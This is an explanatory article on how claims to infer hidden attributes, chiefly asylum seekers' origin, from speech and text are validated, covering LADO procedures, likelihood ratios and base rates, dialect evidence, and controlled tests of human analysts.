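# Validating AI claims to infer hidden attributes from speech and text

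## What is inferred from language, and what a valid inference means

An asylum seeker who arrives without a passport has few ways of proving where they come from. In some countries the authorities then record the person in conversation, usually for twenty minutes or more, and an analyst judges from pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary whether the speaker comes from the place they name. This is called language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO), or origin analysis. It is an attempt to infer a hidden attribute, meaning a fact about a person that their speech or writing does not state. Governments, courts and companies also use language to infer who people are and what they intend, increasingly with AI, and each use raises the question of what evidence would show that the inference works.

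### Origin analysis in practice

*Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)* (Wilson, 2016) traces the practice to Sweden in 1993, when the immigration authority gave its language section the job of testing applicants whose origin it doubted. Asylum applications were rising across Europe (in the UK they went from just over 4,000 in 1988 to more than 44,000 in 1991), and some politicians were talking about asylum cheats. The Swedish section, which later became a company called Eqvator, did about 2,500 tests a year between 1993 and 1997. Switzerland and the Netherlands also set up government units, and a second Swedish company, Sprakab, opened in 2000. British courts later examined Sprakab's reports at length.

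Sources disagree on how many states use origin analysis today. Manzotti's *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin* cites a 2022 count by the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), which lists seven EU members (Austria, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden) plus Switzerland, with six more members considering it. The UK, which is not in that count, also uses the method. The publisher's description of Patrick, Schmid and Zwaan's *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin* (2019) refers to "most European" governments, which is hard to reconcile with seven of 27 EU members, and gives a volume of around 10,000 analyses a year. Most applicants never take the test. In the UK, it reached about 5% of asylum intake during two periods in 2008 and 2009, according to the Home Office's *Language analysis testing of asylum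 applicants* (2011).

Government units do the language analysis in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Norway, with help from contracted speakers of the languages. Most other governments buy it from private companies, according to Matras's *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)* (2023). Matras, a linguist, has written counter-reports for rejected applicants and sharply criticises those companies. The UK has used two Swedish firms, Sprakab and Verified, and its current supplier is The Big Word, according to the Home Office's *Language analysis* (2026). The analysts may be linguists, trained native speakers, or a pair with one of each, and linguists have argued for twenty years about which of these arrangements to trust.

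The British procedure is a reasonable specimen, and the Home Office's *Language analysis (accessible)* (2025) lays it out step by step:

- An officer must have a specific reason to doubt the claimed origin, such as contradictory statements or an accent that does not seem to fit. A senior caseworker must approve the test.
- The applicant talks to an analyst by video call for 20 to 30 minutes, without giving a name or any reason for seeking asylum.
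- The supplier normally sends a preliminary opinion within half an hour. The full report follows within three working days if the analyst supports the claimed origin, and within five if not.
- The analyst grades the fit between the speech and the claimed linguistic community on five steps, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely", with "can neither confirm nor refute" in the middle. If the fit is poor, the analyst also assesses an alternative community.
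- The officer weighs the report with the other evidence and may not rest the decision on it alone.

Applicants no longer have to consent to any of this, and officers may hold an unexplained refusal against them. Other countries use different procedures. Matras reports that Dutch officials interview people face to face for about an hour, through an interpreter who has no part in the assessment. EU law prescribes no uniform procedure, according to the flyer for *CELIA*, an EU project under the Dutch Immigration and Naturalisation Service (IND).

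### Three kinds of inference

Origin, like age or occupation, is a personal trait that people try to infer from language. AI systems try to infer it through automatic dialect recognition. Germany has used a system called DIAS on asylum applicants since 2017, and the IND hopes to have an Arabic dialect identifier that other European states could use, though not before 2028. Inferences about identity concern which individual is speaking or writing, as when a bank's voice-recognition software checks that a caller is the account holder. Inferences about intent concern what a person means to do or conceal, as when an AI company runs a classifier over chatbot conversations to find users who may be planning violence.

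These tasks differ a good deal in difficulty, but in all of them people can measure only properties of sound or text, and must infer what they want to know from those measurements.

### From a recording to a decision

In an asylum case, getting from language to a judgement on the applicant involves several inferences. The analyst starts with sound (or, for a written text, spelling and word choice) and assigns it to a language variety, a term that covers languages, dialects and accents. From the variety, the analyst infers the place of socialisation, meaning where the person learned to speak among others. An official then infers a nationality from that place, and uses the nationality to judge whether the applicant is credible.

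The Language and National Origin Group's *Guidelines for the Use of Language Analysis* (2004), published by nineteen linguists, state that language analysis cannot reliably determine nationality, because nationality is a political or bureaucratic characteristic with no necessary connection to language. They add that it can sometimes support reasonable conclusions about the country where a speaker was socialised. EUAA's *Practical Guide Nationality* (2025) quotes a legal scholar's description of nationality as "not a physical or biological, but a legal fact". People acquire nationality through a parent, through birth on a state's territory or through naturalisation, so a person can hold a country's nationality without ever having lived among speakers of its language.

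Officials still want to know an applicant's nationality, because asylum decisions depend on whether the person would be in danger in their country of nationality. For applications lodged since June 2026, EU rules require an accelerated examination, with some exceptions, if 20% or fewer of applicants of that nationality are granted protection. A mistake about nationality can therefore now change the procedure as well as the outcome.

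Matras gives a case in which one step can be right and a later one wrong. An applicant was born in Syria to an Egyptian mother, moved to Egypt at a young age and later sought protection in the UK. In Matras's account, Verified would test the hypothesis that this person is Syrian and set the rest of the biography aside. Suppose the analyst hears Egyptian Arabic and concludes that the speaker grew up in Egypt. Both findings could be correct. An official who then concluded that the applicant is not a Syrian national could still be wrong, and would be wrong to call the applicant a liar, since the applicant had mentioned Egypt from the start.

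So a test of one step does not validate the next. If a program assigns 95% of recordings to the right dialect, that is evidence about the step from sound to variety. Testing the step to socialisation requires speakers with known life histories, including people who moved or grew up with two dialects. No collection of recordings, however large, can test the step to nationality, because nationality depends on documents, parentage and the law of the state concerned. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The same program can have good construct validity as a dialect recogniser and very little as a nationality test. Officials can easily confuse the two uses. Manzotti notes that German guidance presents DIAS as a tool for establishing nationality or country of origin, although its output is a list of languages or dialects with probabilities.

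### Ground truth, errors and base rates

Scoring any of these inferences requires ground truth, the independently known correct answer. Early evaluations in Sweden used a plausible substitute that could be wrong. The Swedish Migration Board and Eqvator, which was in effect evaluating its own analyses, looked at rejected applicants whom Sweden had sent to the country named by a language analysis, and counted the analysis as correct if that country admitted them. Wilson reports that, by this criterion, the analyses were correct in 78 of 90 cases (87%) in 1996 and 40 of 49 (82%) in 1998. But border officials may admit non-nationals or turn away nationals. These figures therefore measure how often analysts and border officials agreed, and nobody knows how often both were wrong about the same person.

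In real cases, the true origin of an undocumented person often remains unknown. Researchers therefore tend to test analysts and programs on volunteers whose background they know, and then have to argue that the volunteers resemble asylum seekers.

When the truth is known, an analyst's conclusions can be checked for two kinds of error. A false alarm is a truthful claim that the analyst reports as unsupported, which can send a refugee back to danger. A missed case is a false claim that the analyst reports as supported, which can give protection to someone who has no right to it. Any analyst can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so a figure for only one of them is little evidence of accuracy.

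The base rate is the share of people in the tested group who have the attribute in question. For origin analysis, this is the share who make a false claim. It is unknown, and probably quite different from the share among all asylum seekers, because officers send people for testing when they already have doubts. The 2011 Home Office study warns that the tested applicants were not a random selection, but still takes differences in outcome between tested and untested cases as a sign that testing detects abuse. That is weak evidence, because officers chose people for testing whose claims they already doubted, and the analyses were then used in the decisions that the study counted.

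The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. If 80% of speakers in one region use a pronunciation and 8% in another do, the ratio is ten in favour of the first region. If 80% use it in both, the ratio is one, and the pronunciation doesn't help distinguish between the two regions, even if it is typical of the one the applicant named.

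The value of a result therefore depends on which alternative is tested. Matras objects that Verified compared every Kurdish-speaking applicant from Syria with the same alternative, Iraq. Kurmanji Kurdish is often very similar across the border regions of Turkey, northern Syria and northern Iraq, according to *Language analysis in asylum applications*, a guide from Multilingual Manchester, the project that Matras founded. Evidence that favours Syria over Iraq may not help distinguish Syria from Turkey.

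### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A likelihood ratio changes a prior belief by a fixed rule:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is false before anyone hears the analysis, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

A hypothetical analysis reports 90% of false claims and 10% of truthful claims as unsupported. This result is nine times as likely for a false claim as for a truthful one, so its likelihood ratio is nine. If 100 of 1,000 tested applicants make false claims, the prior odds of a false claim are 100 to 900, or one to nine. Multiplying by nine gives odds of one to one, so an applicant whose claim is reported as unsupported is as likely to be truthful as not. The counts are equal because the analysis reports 90 of the 100 false claims and 90 of the 900 truthful ones as unsupported.

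That analysis is right about 900 people in 1,000, an accuracy of 90%. If half the applicants had been making false claims, it would still have been 90% accurate, but nine in ten adverse reports would have been correct. The chance that an adverse report is correct therefore depends on the proportion of applicants making false claims, even when accuracy stays the same.

Accuracy also doesn't show how many errors are false alarms and how many are missed cases. Each of the three invented analyses below is 90% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims. The last column shows how often an adverse report would be correct in a group where one claim in ten is false.

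| Analysis | False claims caught | False alarms among truthful claims | Likelihood ratio of an adverse report | Adverse reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Cautious | 81% | 1% | 81 | 90% |
| Suspicious | 99% | 19% | 5.2 | 37% |

A caseworker who knew only that an analysis was "90% accurate" could not tell which row applied. How good the figures in the last column need to be depends on how the analysis will be used. The IND wants quick indications, whether from software or a human listener, to be used only for deciding whether a claim needs further investigation, and it wants a full expert analysis behind any refusal that relies on language. A false alarm rate that is tolerable when deciding whether to investigate could be indefensible when refusing a claim.

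An overall figure also combines strong results with weak ones. An analyst who hears a dozen distinctive features and one who hears two doubtful ones may both report a mismatch, and the average for all such reports describes neither. It helps to check calibration, which is the agreement between the stated strength of a conclusion and how often such conclusions are right. If a system gives many answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them should be correct. The Language and National Origin Group wanted linguists to state their certainty only in words, because it considered this kind of analysis unsuited to statistics. Its caution is fair, since a number with no data behind it is worse than a word. But an officer who reads "unlikely" has to decide how much weight to give it, and different officers will decide differently. Researchers can also check the calibration of a word, by collecting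 reports that used it in cases where the truth is known and counting how many were right.

The wording that the guidelines recommend, such as "it is likely that this person was socialised in country Y", is also a problem. Read literally, it states a posterior probability, which requires a prior, and the analyst of a short recording is poorly placed to supply one. If the analyst reported a likelihood ratio or a verbal equivalent instead, the official who has the whole file could supply the prior.

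The official must then avoid counting the same evidence twice. British guidance lists an accent that seems inconsistent with the claimed origin as one reason to order a test. If the accent raised the officer's suspicion and the analyst then reports the same accent, the report adds much less evidence than its likelihood ratio indicates. The odds rule holds only when the ratio measures what the analysis adds to the evidence already in the prior.

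## Why speech and writing carry signs of origin, and where the link breaks

Origin analysis can work only if some features of speech are more common among people who grew up in one place than among those who grew up elsewhere. Even its critics accept that such features exist. In *Testing the Claims of Asylum Seekers*, Eades (2009) calls much of the analysis used on asylum seekers superficial, but in the earlier *Applied linguistics and language analysis in asylum seeker cases*, Eades had granted that linguists would not dispute that the way people speak contains clues about their origins.

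### How speech comes to carry a place

Children copy the speech around them in more detail than anyone could teach them. Philadelphia speakers follow a complicated pattern in pronouncing the "short a" vowel. They tense and raise it in "mad" and "bad", for example, but not in "sad". Roberts and Labov studied 18 Philadelphia children aged three and four and found that most had already learned the pattern. Nearly all of them matched both their parents and a group of local adults.

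When New York City's pattern of tense vowels spread to northern New Jersey, Albany, Cincinnati and New Orleans, it lost the structural rules about where the tense vowel belongs. Labov's *Transmission and diffusion* attributes such losses to adults being less able than children to learn these rules. Someone who picks up a dialect late may therefore produce its sounds without following the rules for where they occur.

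Children may learn details of speech that are too fine for linguists to write down. Nolan (2012), in *Degrees of freedom in speech production*, argues that speaking is a motor skill, and that phoneticians give the same symbol to sounds that differ in timing and coordination. The Language and National Origin Group had compared a native speaker to a good tennis player who cannot analyse muscle movements. In *Phonetic degrees of freedom*, Nolan replies that linguists' descriptions don't cover muscle movements either, and are closer to a commentator calling out "serve" and "backhand". On this view, native speakers should hear distinctions that written descriptions miss. Nolan treats this as the default assumption until it is disproved, and concedes that nobody has shown how far listeners use such detail.

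Grammar and vocabulary also vary by region, and a combination of features can be far more informative than any one of them. In Arabic, the word for "not", as in "not hungry", is *miš* in North Africa, Egypt and the southern Levant, and *mu* in Syria and Iraq. A speaker who says *miš* could therefore come from many countries, however often they repeat it. Matras argues that if the speaker also uses a hard *g* where Palestinians would use a *j* sound, this rules out Palestine and makes Egypt highly probable.

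In *LADO as forensic speaker profiling*, Foulkes, French and Wilson (2019) treat origin analysis as one use of speaker profiling, in which phoneticians work out what they can about an unknown person from a recording. They stress that the link between a feature and a region may be statistical, and that one feature can have several explanations. An English *s* made with the tongue near the upper teeth could be a lisp, or a trace of Castilian Spanish or Bengali, so the analyst checks which other features occur with it.

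Foulkes and colleagues' best example is from the 1970s, when English police received a tape of a man discussing the Yorkshire Ripper murders. The dialectologist Stanley Ellis noticed that the man tended to drop his *h*'s, as people do in the north-east south of Newcastle, and that his vowel in words like "time" was more typical of Sunderland than of the areas on either side. Ellis compared the tape with recordings of local speakers, then interviewed residents to narrow the area further. In 2005 police arrested the speaker, a hoaxer, who lived within two miles of the area Ellis had picked. The result is impressive, but as far as Foulkes and colleagues know, it is the only profiling case published in full, so it doesn't show how often such analyses are wrong.

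Early habits can also survive a long effort to hide them. In 2005, British police arrested a man who called himself Lord Buckingham and whose ex-wife and children believed the title was real. His accent was mostly that of south-eastern England, but he sometimes pronounced the *r* in "car", left the *y* sound out of "news" and sounded the *l* in "Palmer". Foulkes and colleagues report that they judged him most likely American, and within days a sister in Florida, where he had disappeared in 1983, recognised his photograph. The case was still hard, and a Canadian linguist they consulted leaned towards a non-standard British dialect.

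Matras lists mistakes that may reveal an imitator. One is using *mu*, the distinctively Syrian "not", before a verb, where Syrians say *ma*. Another is saying *baʕde hēk* for "and then", which puts a Syrian word into an Egyptian phrase. One would expect these mistakes from someone who has learned the sound of a dialect without its rules. But Matras drew the list from asylum cases, where the speaker's true origin is often unknown, so nobody can say how reliably the mistakes separate imitators from honest speakers.

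An inconsistent accent is weaker evidence of pretence than it looks, because honest adults who move also partly change their speech. *Reassignment of consonant allophones in rapid dialect acquisition* (German et al., 2013) cites the example of Canadians who partly acquired an American accent after moving to Alabama. In the paper's own experiment, every speaker learned to pronounce *r* as a flap, a quick tap of the tongue, at least some of the time, and still did so a week later.

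Writing preserves only some of these signs. It can show whether someone uses the Syrian word for "tomato", *banadora*, or the Egyptian *tamatim*. But ordinary Arabic spelling doesn't show the difference in stress between Syrian *mádrase* and Egyptian *madrása* ("school"), and many people write in Standard Arabic rather than dialect. Transcribers can remove still more. In a Ghanaian drugs case that Foulkes and colleagues worked on, a radio station secretary typed up a recording entirely in standard English, although the men on it had been switching between Ghanaian English, Twi and some Hausa.

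### Where the link breaks

The link between speech and national origin breaks most simply where people on both sides of a border speak the same variety. Ethnic Armenians in Armenia and Azerbaijan share a standard variety, and Hazaras in Afghanistan and Pakistan both speak Hazaragi. The Language and National Origin Group, which gives these examples, concludes that in such regions analysis may identify the region where a person was socialised, but not the country. It wants analysts to specify beforehand which features, if any, reliably separate the regional varieties, and to be ready to report that language cannot answer the question.

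Even where neighbouring dialects differ, the change is often gradual, because different features seldom change at the same place. City speakers across the Levant, like people in Cairo, use a catch in the throat where older Arabic had a *q*. Palestinians also share *miš* with Egyptians, but not the hard *g*. An analyst who heard only the first two features could easily mistake a Palestinian for an Egyptian.

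Moving to a new region can erase these signs, especially in young people. *Dialect Acquisition* (Chambers, 1992) studied six Canadian youngsters whose families had moved to southern England and, drawing also on other studies, proposed eight principles of how newcomers adapt, with varying success, to a new dialect. A later case study, *How'd you get that accent?* (2007), followed three Canadian children in England for six years. It focused on the North American pronunciation of "putting", which sounds like "pudding". The children gradually used the British pronunciation more often, and all three ended up sounding local. An analyst who placed them in England would have identified where they lived but not where they came from.

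The linguist Monika Schmid described more extreme losses in a 2014 lecture reported by the University of Oslo. Adults who had been adopted from Korea to France between the ages of three and nine could no longer recognise the simplest Korean words. In her own research, Schmid found that German Jews who emigrated when Hitler first came to power tended to keep their German better than those who left after the pogrom of November 1938, even though the earlier emigrants had been away longer. Trauma may have changed how the later emigrants felt about the language. Schmid concluded from such evidence that the people who most need protection often have the hardest time showing through language where they come from. She may be right, but most asylum seekers have not lost contact with their first language as completely as the adoptees had, and these studies don't show how many are affected.

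Signs of origin are probably mixed more often than completely lost. Matras describes a Kurmanji speaker from a Syrian village two kilometres from Iraq, whose family fled to an Iraqi refugee camp when he was eight. His word for "my mother" was more likely in Syria, while his word for "here" matched Iraq. He alternated between two forms of "she said", one documented in Syria and the other in Iraq.

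The interview can change how an applicant speaks. People tend to adjust to whoever they are talking to, and many drop rural features in front of an official. If the interpreter speaks a standard dialect, the applicant may try to speak it too. In Syrian Arabic "year" is *sine*, while in both Egyptian and formal Standard Arabic it is *sana*. A Syrian speaking carefully may therefore say *sana*, and an analyst choosing between Syria and Egypt may count it as Egyptian. Matras says the contractor Verified did this.

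Many applicants also grew up with more than one language, and an instruction to use only one can go badly wrong. A 17-year-old who said he came from Qamishli in Syria had been speaking Kurmanji with Verified's interviewer for about five minutes when the interviewer told him to continue in his "mother tongue", which in Kurdish is literally "the language of your mother". The boy explained that his mother was from Iraq and had spoken Sorani, another Kurdish language, to him. He got no further guidance and switched to Sorani. According to Matras, the report then stated that he could not speak Kurmanji. In Sierra Leone, speakers often don't separate Krio, the country's creole, from the local English, and the Language and National Origin Group warns that it may be impossible for them to speak only one on request.

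Finally, for some varieties, no one has written the description an analyst would need. Foulkes and colleagues know of no published account of how the English of Sylheti speakers, from north-east Bangladesh, differs from that of other Bengali speakers, although native listeners can sometimes hear the difference. According to a conference abstract from the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics (IAFPA), one language analysis office had no published source to settle arguments about the Swahili of Burundi, so a staff member went to Bujumbura to record it.

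Analysts can mistake a gap in the literature for a fact about the dialect. Verified once reported that a Kurmanji speaker could not be Syrian because he said *xarin* for "food" instead of *xwarin*. Its published source linked *xarin* to Iraq and part of Turkey, but was based on the speech of one man from Turkey and did not cover Syria. Matras's database has both forms in both Syria and Iraq, and Verified's own Syrian-raised interviewer had used both in a single sentence.

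### The 2004 Guidelines and their reception

The Language and National Origin Group was aware of most of these problems when it published its eleven guidelines. It distinguishes socialisation from nationality and wants linguists to be free to reject a recording that is too short, too noisy or made with an unsuitable interpreter.

The group accepts judgements only from qualified linguists with up-to-date expertise in the language concerned and in how it differs from neighbouring languages. The signs of expertise it lists are higher degrees, peer-reviewed publications, membership of professional bodies and reports that use proper phonetic transcription. It says native speakers without linguistic training should not be asked to make these judgements.

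The executive committee of the British Association for Applied Linguistics endorsed the Language and National Origin Group's Guidelines, and the American Association for Applied Linguistics' *Resolution on Guidelines for the Use of Language Analysis* (2006) endorsed them "without change". The UN refugee agency hosts the Guidelines on its document site but notes that it does not necessarily endorse them.

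Forensic phoneticians were less enthusiastic, since many work with native speakers and read the text as discouraging that. A 2009 resolution in IAFPA's *Resolutions* recognises two arrangements: trained native speakers working under a linguist's supervision, and linguists with in-depth research knowledge of the language. It adds that being a native speaker or a linguist does not by itself qualify someone as an analyst, and recommends specific training and testing.

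Supporters of the Guidelines have since explained that they never meant to exclude native speakers altogether, so the remaining disagreement is only about whether the responsible linguist must know the language. Foulkes and colleagues complained in 2019 that nobody had revised the Guidelines despite repeated calls to do so. At a meeting in Leiden in 2008, four agencies agreed on minimum requirements for analysts but never published them.

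IAFPA seems to have the stronger argument on one point. Degrees and publications show that a person has studied a language, but only testing would show whether they can tell where a stranger comes from using a 20-minute recording.

### One place or a whole life

Matras thinks the failures all come from wrongly assuming that each language variety belongs to a place, that its speakers all use it alike, and that every person has one identifiable native language. Matras and like-minded sociolinguists start instead from a person's repertoire, the languages, dialects and styles that the person builds up over a lifetime and chooses among depending on the listener. In their view, the analyst should ask whether the applicant's speech is compatible with the life the applicant describes and, if it isn't, what else could explain it.

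Hoskin, Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes (2020) reply on behalf of practitioners in *Improving objectivity, balance and forensic fitness in LAAP*. Hoskin has defended Verified's methods in print, and Cambier-Langeveld has written on behalf of a government agency. They repeatedly discuss a 17-year-old who said he had left Syria at 13, spent two years in Egypt and later shared a flat with an Egyptian. His speech had Egyptian features, and Matras found the mixture consistent with the teenager's account.

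Hoskin and colleagues object that a fit with one story does not show how strong the evidence is, because a rival story might fit as well or better. They also doubt that anyone can test the effect of a few years' contact. They argue that most adaptation is temporary, and that measuring the lasting part would take recordings of many similar people before and after similar moves. Another risk is that an analyst will tailor the explanation to fit the speech. In a Dutch case, an applicant who had reportedly lived in Syria for 45 years claimed to speak only Kurmanji. A counter-expert heard something like a foreign accent and suggested that she might have spoken Assyrian as a child, though she had not said so in any of her original statements. Hoskin and colleagues conclude that analysts should test only the primary place of socialisation, and always against an alternative. They also criticise Verified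 for considering an alternative only after rejecting the applicant's claim.

A likelihood ratio shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose, with invented figures, that an Egyptian form turns up in recordings of 90% of Egyptians, 2% of Syrians who never left home and 40% of Syrians who spent two teenage years in Egypt. The form is then 45 times as likely in a recording of an Egyptian as in one of a Syrian who never left home, but only 2.25 times as likely as in one of a Syrian with the history the boy gave.

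Matras is right that leaving the move out of the analysis applies the 2% figure to someone it doesn't describe. But Hoskin and colleagues are right that nobody has measured the 40%, and an analyst who is free to guess it can make almost any story fit. It would help to record the applicant's life history before the test and compare that whole history with a rival one. If there are no data on people with such histories, the analyst should not give a conclusion.

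The disagreement has practical consequences. Hoskin and colleagues cite an estimate by Maaike Verrips, whose Dutch company arranges counter-analyses. It implies that counter-experts and government analysts disagree in 40% to 70% of cases about whether the speech supports the claimed origin. Applicants usually seek a second analysis after losing, so the rate for all cases could be much lower. Hoskin and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the two sides answering different questions, but when they disagreed on the same question, at least one of them was wrong. Dialectology can show that two groups of speakers differ, which means a recording may contain a usable signal. Measuring how often an analyst or a program reads that signal correctly requires testing them on speakers whose histories are known.

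## Controlled tests of human analysts

Few researchers have tested people on recordings of speakers whose origin was known, and most of those who have done so worked at or with one department at the University of York. The tests grew out of a dispute over whether native speakers without a linguistics degree should judge where a speaker comes from. The IND, Sprakab and Verified use such native speakers as analysts, after in-house training and under a linguist's supervision. LINGUA, the Swiss government's unit, tried them but then chose linguists instead.

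### Ghanaian or Nigerian

Wilson ran the first test for a master's dissertation in 2009 and published revised results with Foulkes in 2011. She played 42 listeners seven recordings of speakers retelling Cinderella or talking freely in English. Five speakers came from Ghana and two from Nigeria. The listeners judged whether each speaker was using Ghanaian English, on a five-step scale from "highly probable" to "highly unlikely" with "unsure" in the middle. The listeners were Ghanaians with no training in linguistics, British linguistics undergraduates, academic phoneticians and working origin analysts. Everyone except the Ghanaians received a three-page guide to Ghanaian pronunciation.

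The Ghanaians were right 86% of the time, the phoneticians 60% and the origin analysts 50%. The Ghanaians never chose "unsure", while the phoneticians chose it about a quarter of the time. When "unsure" answers are excluded, the phoneticians' score rises to 81%, which is not significantly different from the Ghanaians' score, while the students score 68% and the analysts 55%.

The analysts were not doing their usual job, so their score is less alarming than it looks. None had expertise in Ghanaian English, and those who normally consult a native speaker could not do so. Hoskin (2022) adds in *Shifting the Burden* that none was a native speaker of any kind of English, which may have put them at a disadvantage even to the undergraduates. At least one analyst commented on the intonation of every recording, although the guide described vowels and consonants.

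A bigger problem with the percentages is that five of the seven speakers were Ghanaian, so a listener who accepted every speaker as Ghanaian would have scored 71%. That is more than the students or the analysts scored, and not far below the phoneticians' better figure. Every group was more likely to accept a Nigerian than to reject a Ghanaian, the analysts most of all. Since there were only two Nigerian voices, nobody can tell whether the listeners were bad at spotting Nigerians or these two happened to sound Ghanaian.

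In Wilson's study, 44% of the Ghanaians and 10% of the phoneticians were wrong about one recording, while 11% of the Ghanaians and 40% of the phoneticians were wrong about another. If the two groups listen for different things, a native speaker and a linguist working together might catch each other's mistakes. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two recordings and about ten people per group.

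### Native speakers with and without linguistics

Wilson's test could not separate the effect of knowing the variety from that of linguistic training, because no Ghanaian linguists took part. In *A Comparative Analysis of Nigerian Linguistically-Naïve Native Speakers*, Muhammad-Gombe, French and Chodroff isolated training by comparing 80 Nigerians without linguistic training to 25 Nigerian academic linguists. All were native speakers of Hausa, Igbo, Kanuri or Yoruba. Each participant heard 18 half-minute recordings of people speaking English: four native speakers of each of those languages, one Ghanaian and one Guinean. For each recording, participants had to name the speaker's first language or choose "non-Nigerian".

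The untrained listeners recognised speakers of their own first language 77% of the time, and the linguists 76%. With speakers of the other three Nigerian languages, the untrained listeners scored 45% and the linguists 52%. The linguists' overall advantage was not statistically significant, and the five who were phoneticians or phonologists did not do significantly better than the other linguists.

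Muhammad-Gombe and colleagues take this as support for using educated native speakers without linguistic training, provided they are trained for the task and supervised by a linguist. But finding no difference doesn't show that there is none, since a test with 25 linguists could easily miss a modest benefit. Results in the small subgroups were also erratic. The five Kanuri linguists recognised only 7 of 20 Kanuri recordings (35%), while untrained Kanuri speakers recognised 61 of 80 (76%).

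These five linguists could hear differences but were strict. They rejected 96% of outsiders, but also 65% of their fellow Kanuri speakers. A "no" from them was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely for an outsider as for a Kanuri speaker, so it would be almost worthless as evidence against someone's claim. For the Igbo linguists, the ratio was about ten.

Only 47 of 210 answers (22%) identified the two foreign speakers as non-Nigerian, and random guessing among the five options would have given 42. With only two speakers, this could be bad luck, and having four Nigerian options out of five may have nudged people towards a Nigerian answer. Still, asylum officials usually want to know which country a speaker comes from, and people who recognised their own group's accent fairly well could hardly tell a foreigner from a Nigerian.

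Overall scores varied far more between individuals than between groups, ranging from 17% to 83% among the untrained listeners and from 28% to 78% among the linguists. A group average is therefore a poor guide to how well any one person will judge an applicant's recording.

Other small studies mostly support the view that familiarity with the variety matters. In a 2015 York dissertation on Japanese, Hedegard asked listeners whether speakers came from Tokyo, Kansai or Tohoku. Hoskin reports that untrained native speakers paired with non-native linguists did best, and non-native linguists working alone did worst. This is the only one of these tests that supports the team approach. In the doctoral thesis behind the Nigerian comparison, *A Comparative Phonological Analysis of Varieties of English Spoken by Native Speakers* (2021), Muhammad Gombe also tested 13 phoneticians based in the UK. They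 were most accurate on Yoruba speakers, whose English has well-known markers such as dropping *h* or adding it where it doesn't belong. Outsiders may do well when a variety has such obvious markers.

### Syrians and their neighbours

Hoskin's own test used Arabic, a common language in asylum work. Hoskin was a linguist at Verified from 2015 to 2017, and ran the experiment to develop a new procedure in which applicants would judge recordings themselves. In the last and largest of three Arabic experiments, 79 people listened to 22 speakers reading the same short extract from a folk tale, each in their own dialect, and answered the question "Is this a Syrian accent?" on a five-step scale. Ten speakers were from Damascus, and two each were from Lebanon, Jordan, Iraq, Kuwait, Egypt and Morocco.

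| Listeners | Number | Syrians correctly accepted | Syrians wrongly rejected | Non-Syrians wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrians without linguistic training | 21 | 97% | 1% | 10% |
| Syrian linguists | 10 | 100% | 0% | 7% |
| Other Arabic speakers without linguistic training | 21 | about 65% | 15% | 7% |
| Other Arabic-speaking linguists | 22 | about 65% | 18% | 8% |
| American linguists, not native speakers | 5 | just under 80% | 8% | 5% |

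(The remaining answers were "uncertain".)

The Syrian listeners judged Damascus speakers with near-perfect accuracy, the best result in this literature. If Syrian listeners were as accurate in casework, they would rarely reject a truthful applicant from Damascus. Postgraduate training in linguistics made no significant difference to accuracy once Hoskin accounted for the listeners' origin.

The Syrians had no such advantage in rejecting non-Syrian speakers, as all five groups correctly rejected 80% to 85% of those recordings. The Syrians had the most trouble with Jordanians. Those without linguistic training correctly rejected each of the two Jordanian speakers less than half the time, while Syrian linguists rejected one 60% of the time and the other 50%. Other Arabic speakers without linguistic training rejected the Jordanians 75% to 80% of the time, but were worse than the Syrians at rejecting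 Lebanese speakers.

Several Syrians explained that the Jordanian speakers sounded as if they came from Daraa, a Syrian province on the Jordanian border. That is a reasonable judgment, and the question may have no reliable answer from speech alone. The 10% in the table therefore depends heavily on which speakers were in the test. The untrained Syrians rejected both Egyptians every time, so an agency could truthfully report a lower figure by including more Egyptians or a higher one by including more Jordanians.

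Hoskin suggests that analysts from both sides of the border should assess claims from that region. In a sample from one recent year, analyses by Verified, a former employer of Hoskin's, confirmed 94.5% of claims to come from Syria. Hoskin thinks some of these may have been false acceptances.

### Does a confident listener know more?

An asylum officer usually sees a verdict with a degree of certainty attached, so it matters whether confident analysts are more often right. The results are mixed. Wilson found no significant correlation between confidence and accuracy in any of her four groups, and the Ghanaians strongly preferred the two ends of the confidence scale whether they were right or wrong. In the Nigerian test, confidence and accuracy were related on average, but 33 of the 80 untrained listeners were more confident when they were wrong, compared with only 4 of the 25 linguists. This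 difference is the clearest advantage for linguists in any of these experiments.

Hoskin reports strong correlations between confidence and accuracy in the Syrian test, 0.66 for listeners without linguistic training and 0.70 for linguists. The scoring partly created these correlations, because Hoskin gave every "uncertain" answer zero for both confidence and accuracy, so anyone who chose it often scored low on both. Each calculation also pooled Syrians, who were surer and more accurate, with everyone else. The correlations may therefore show only that Syrians did better than non-Syrians, and they don't show that an individual Syrian is more likely to be right when sure.

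### Eight Dutch cases

In 2007 the Dutch parliament granted an amnesty to a large group of rejected asylum seekers, and some of them could reveal their real identities without losing their new status. This gave the IND 124 old language analyses that it could check against a later account of the person's origin. Cambier-Langeveld (2010), in *The role of linguists and native speakers in language analysis*, examined the eight in which the applicant had also obtained a counter-report. A trained native speaker supervised by a linguist had done each IND analysis. Six linguists wrote the counter-reports, and only one of them was a native speaker of the language. Wilson sets out what each side concluded:

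| Case | Claimed origin | Origin established later | IND's finding | Counter-expert's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | South Sudan | Nigeria | Nigeria | Plausibly Sudan |
| 2 | Sierra Leone | Ghana | Not Sierra Leone | Not Sierra Leone |
| 3 and 4 | Azerbaijan | Armenia | Armenia | Impossible to determine |
| 5 | Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Nigeria | Probably Sierra Leone |
| 6 | Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Possibly Nigeria | Probably Sierra Leone |
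| 7 | Saudi Arabia | Jordan | Definitely Iraq | Possibly Saudi Arabia |
| 8 | Azerbaijan | Armenia | Definitely Armenia | Almost certainly Azerbaijan |

The IND correctly rejected the claimed origin in all eight cases. The counter-experts rejected it only in case 2, in a report by the native speaker.

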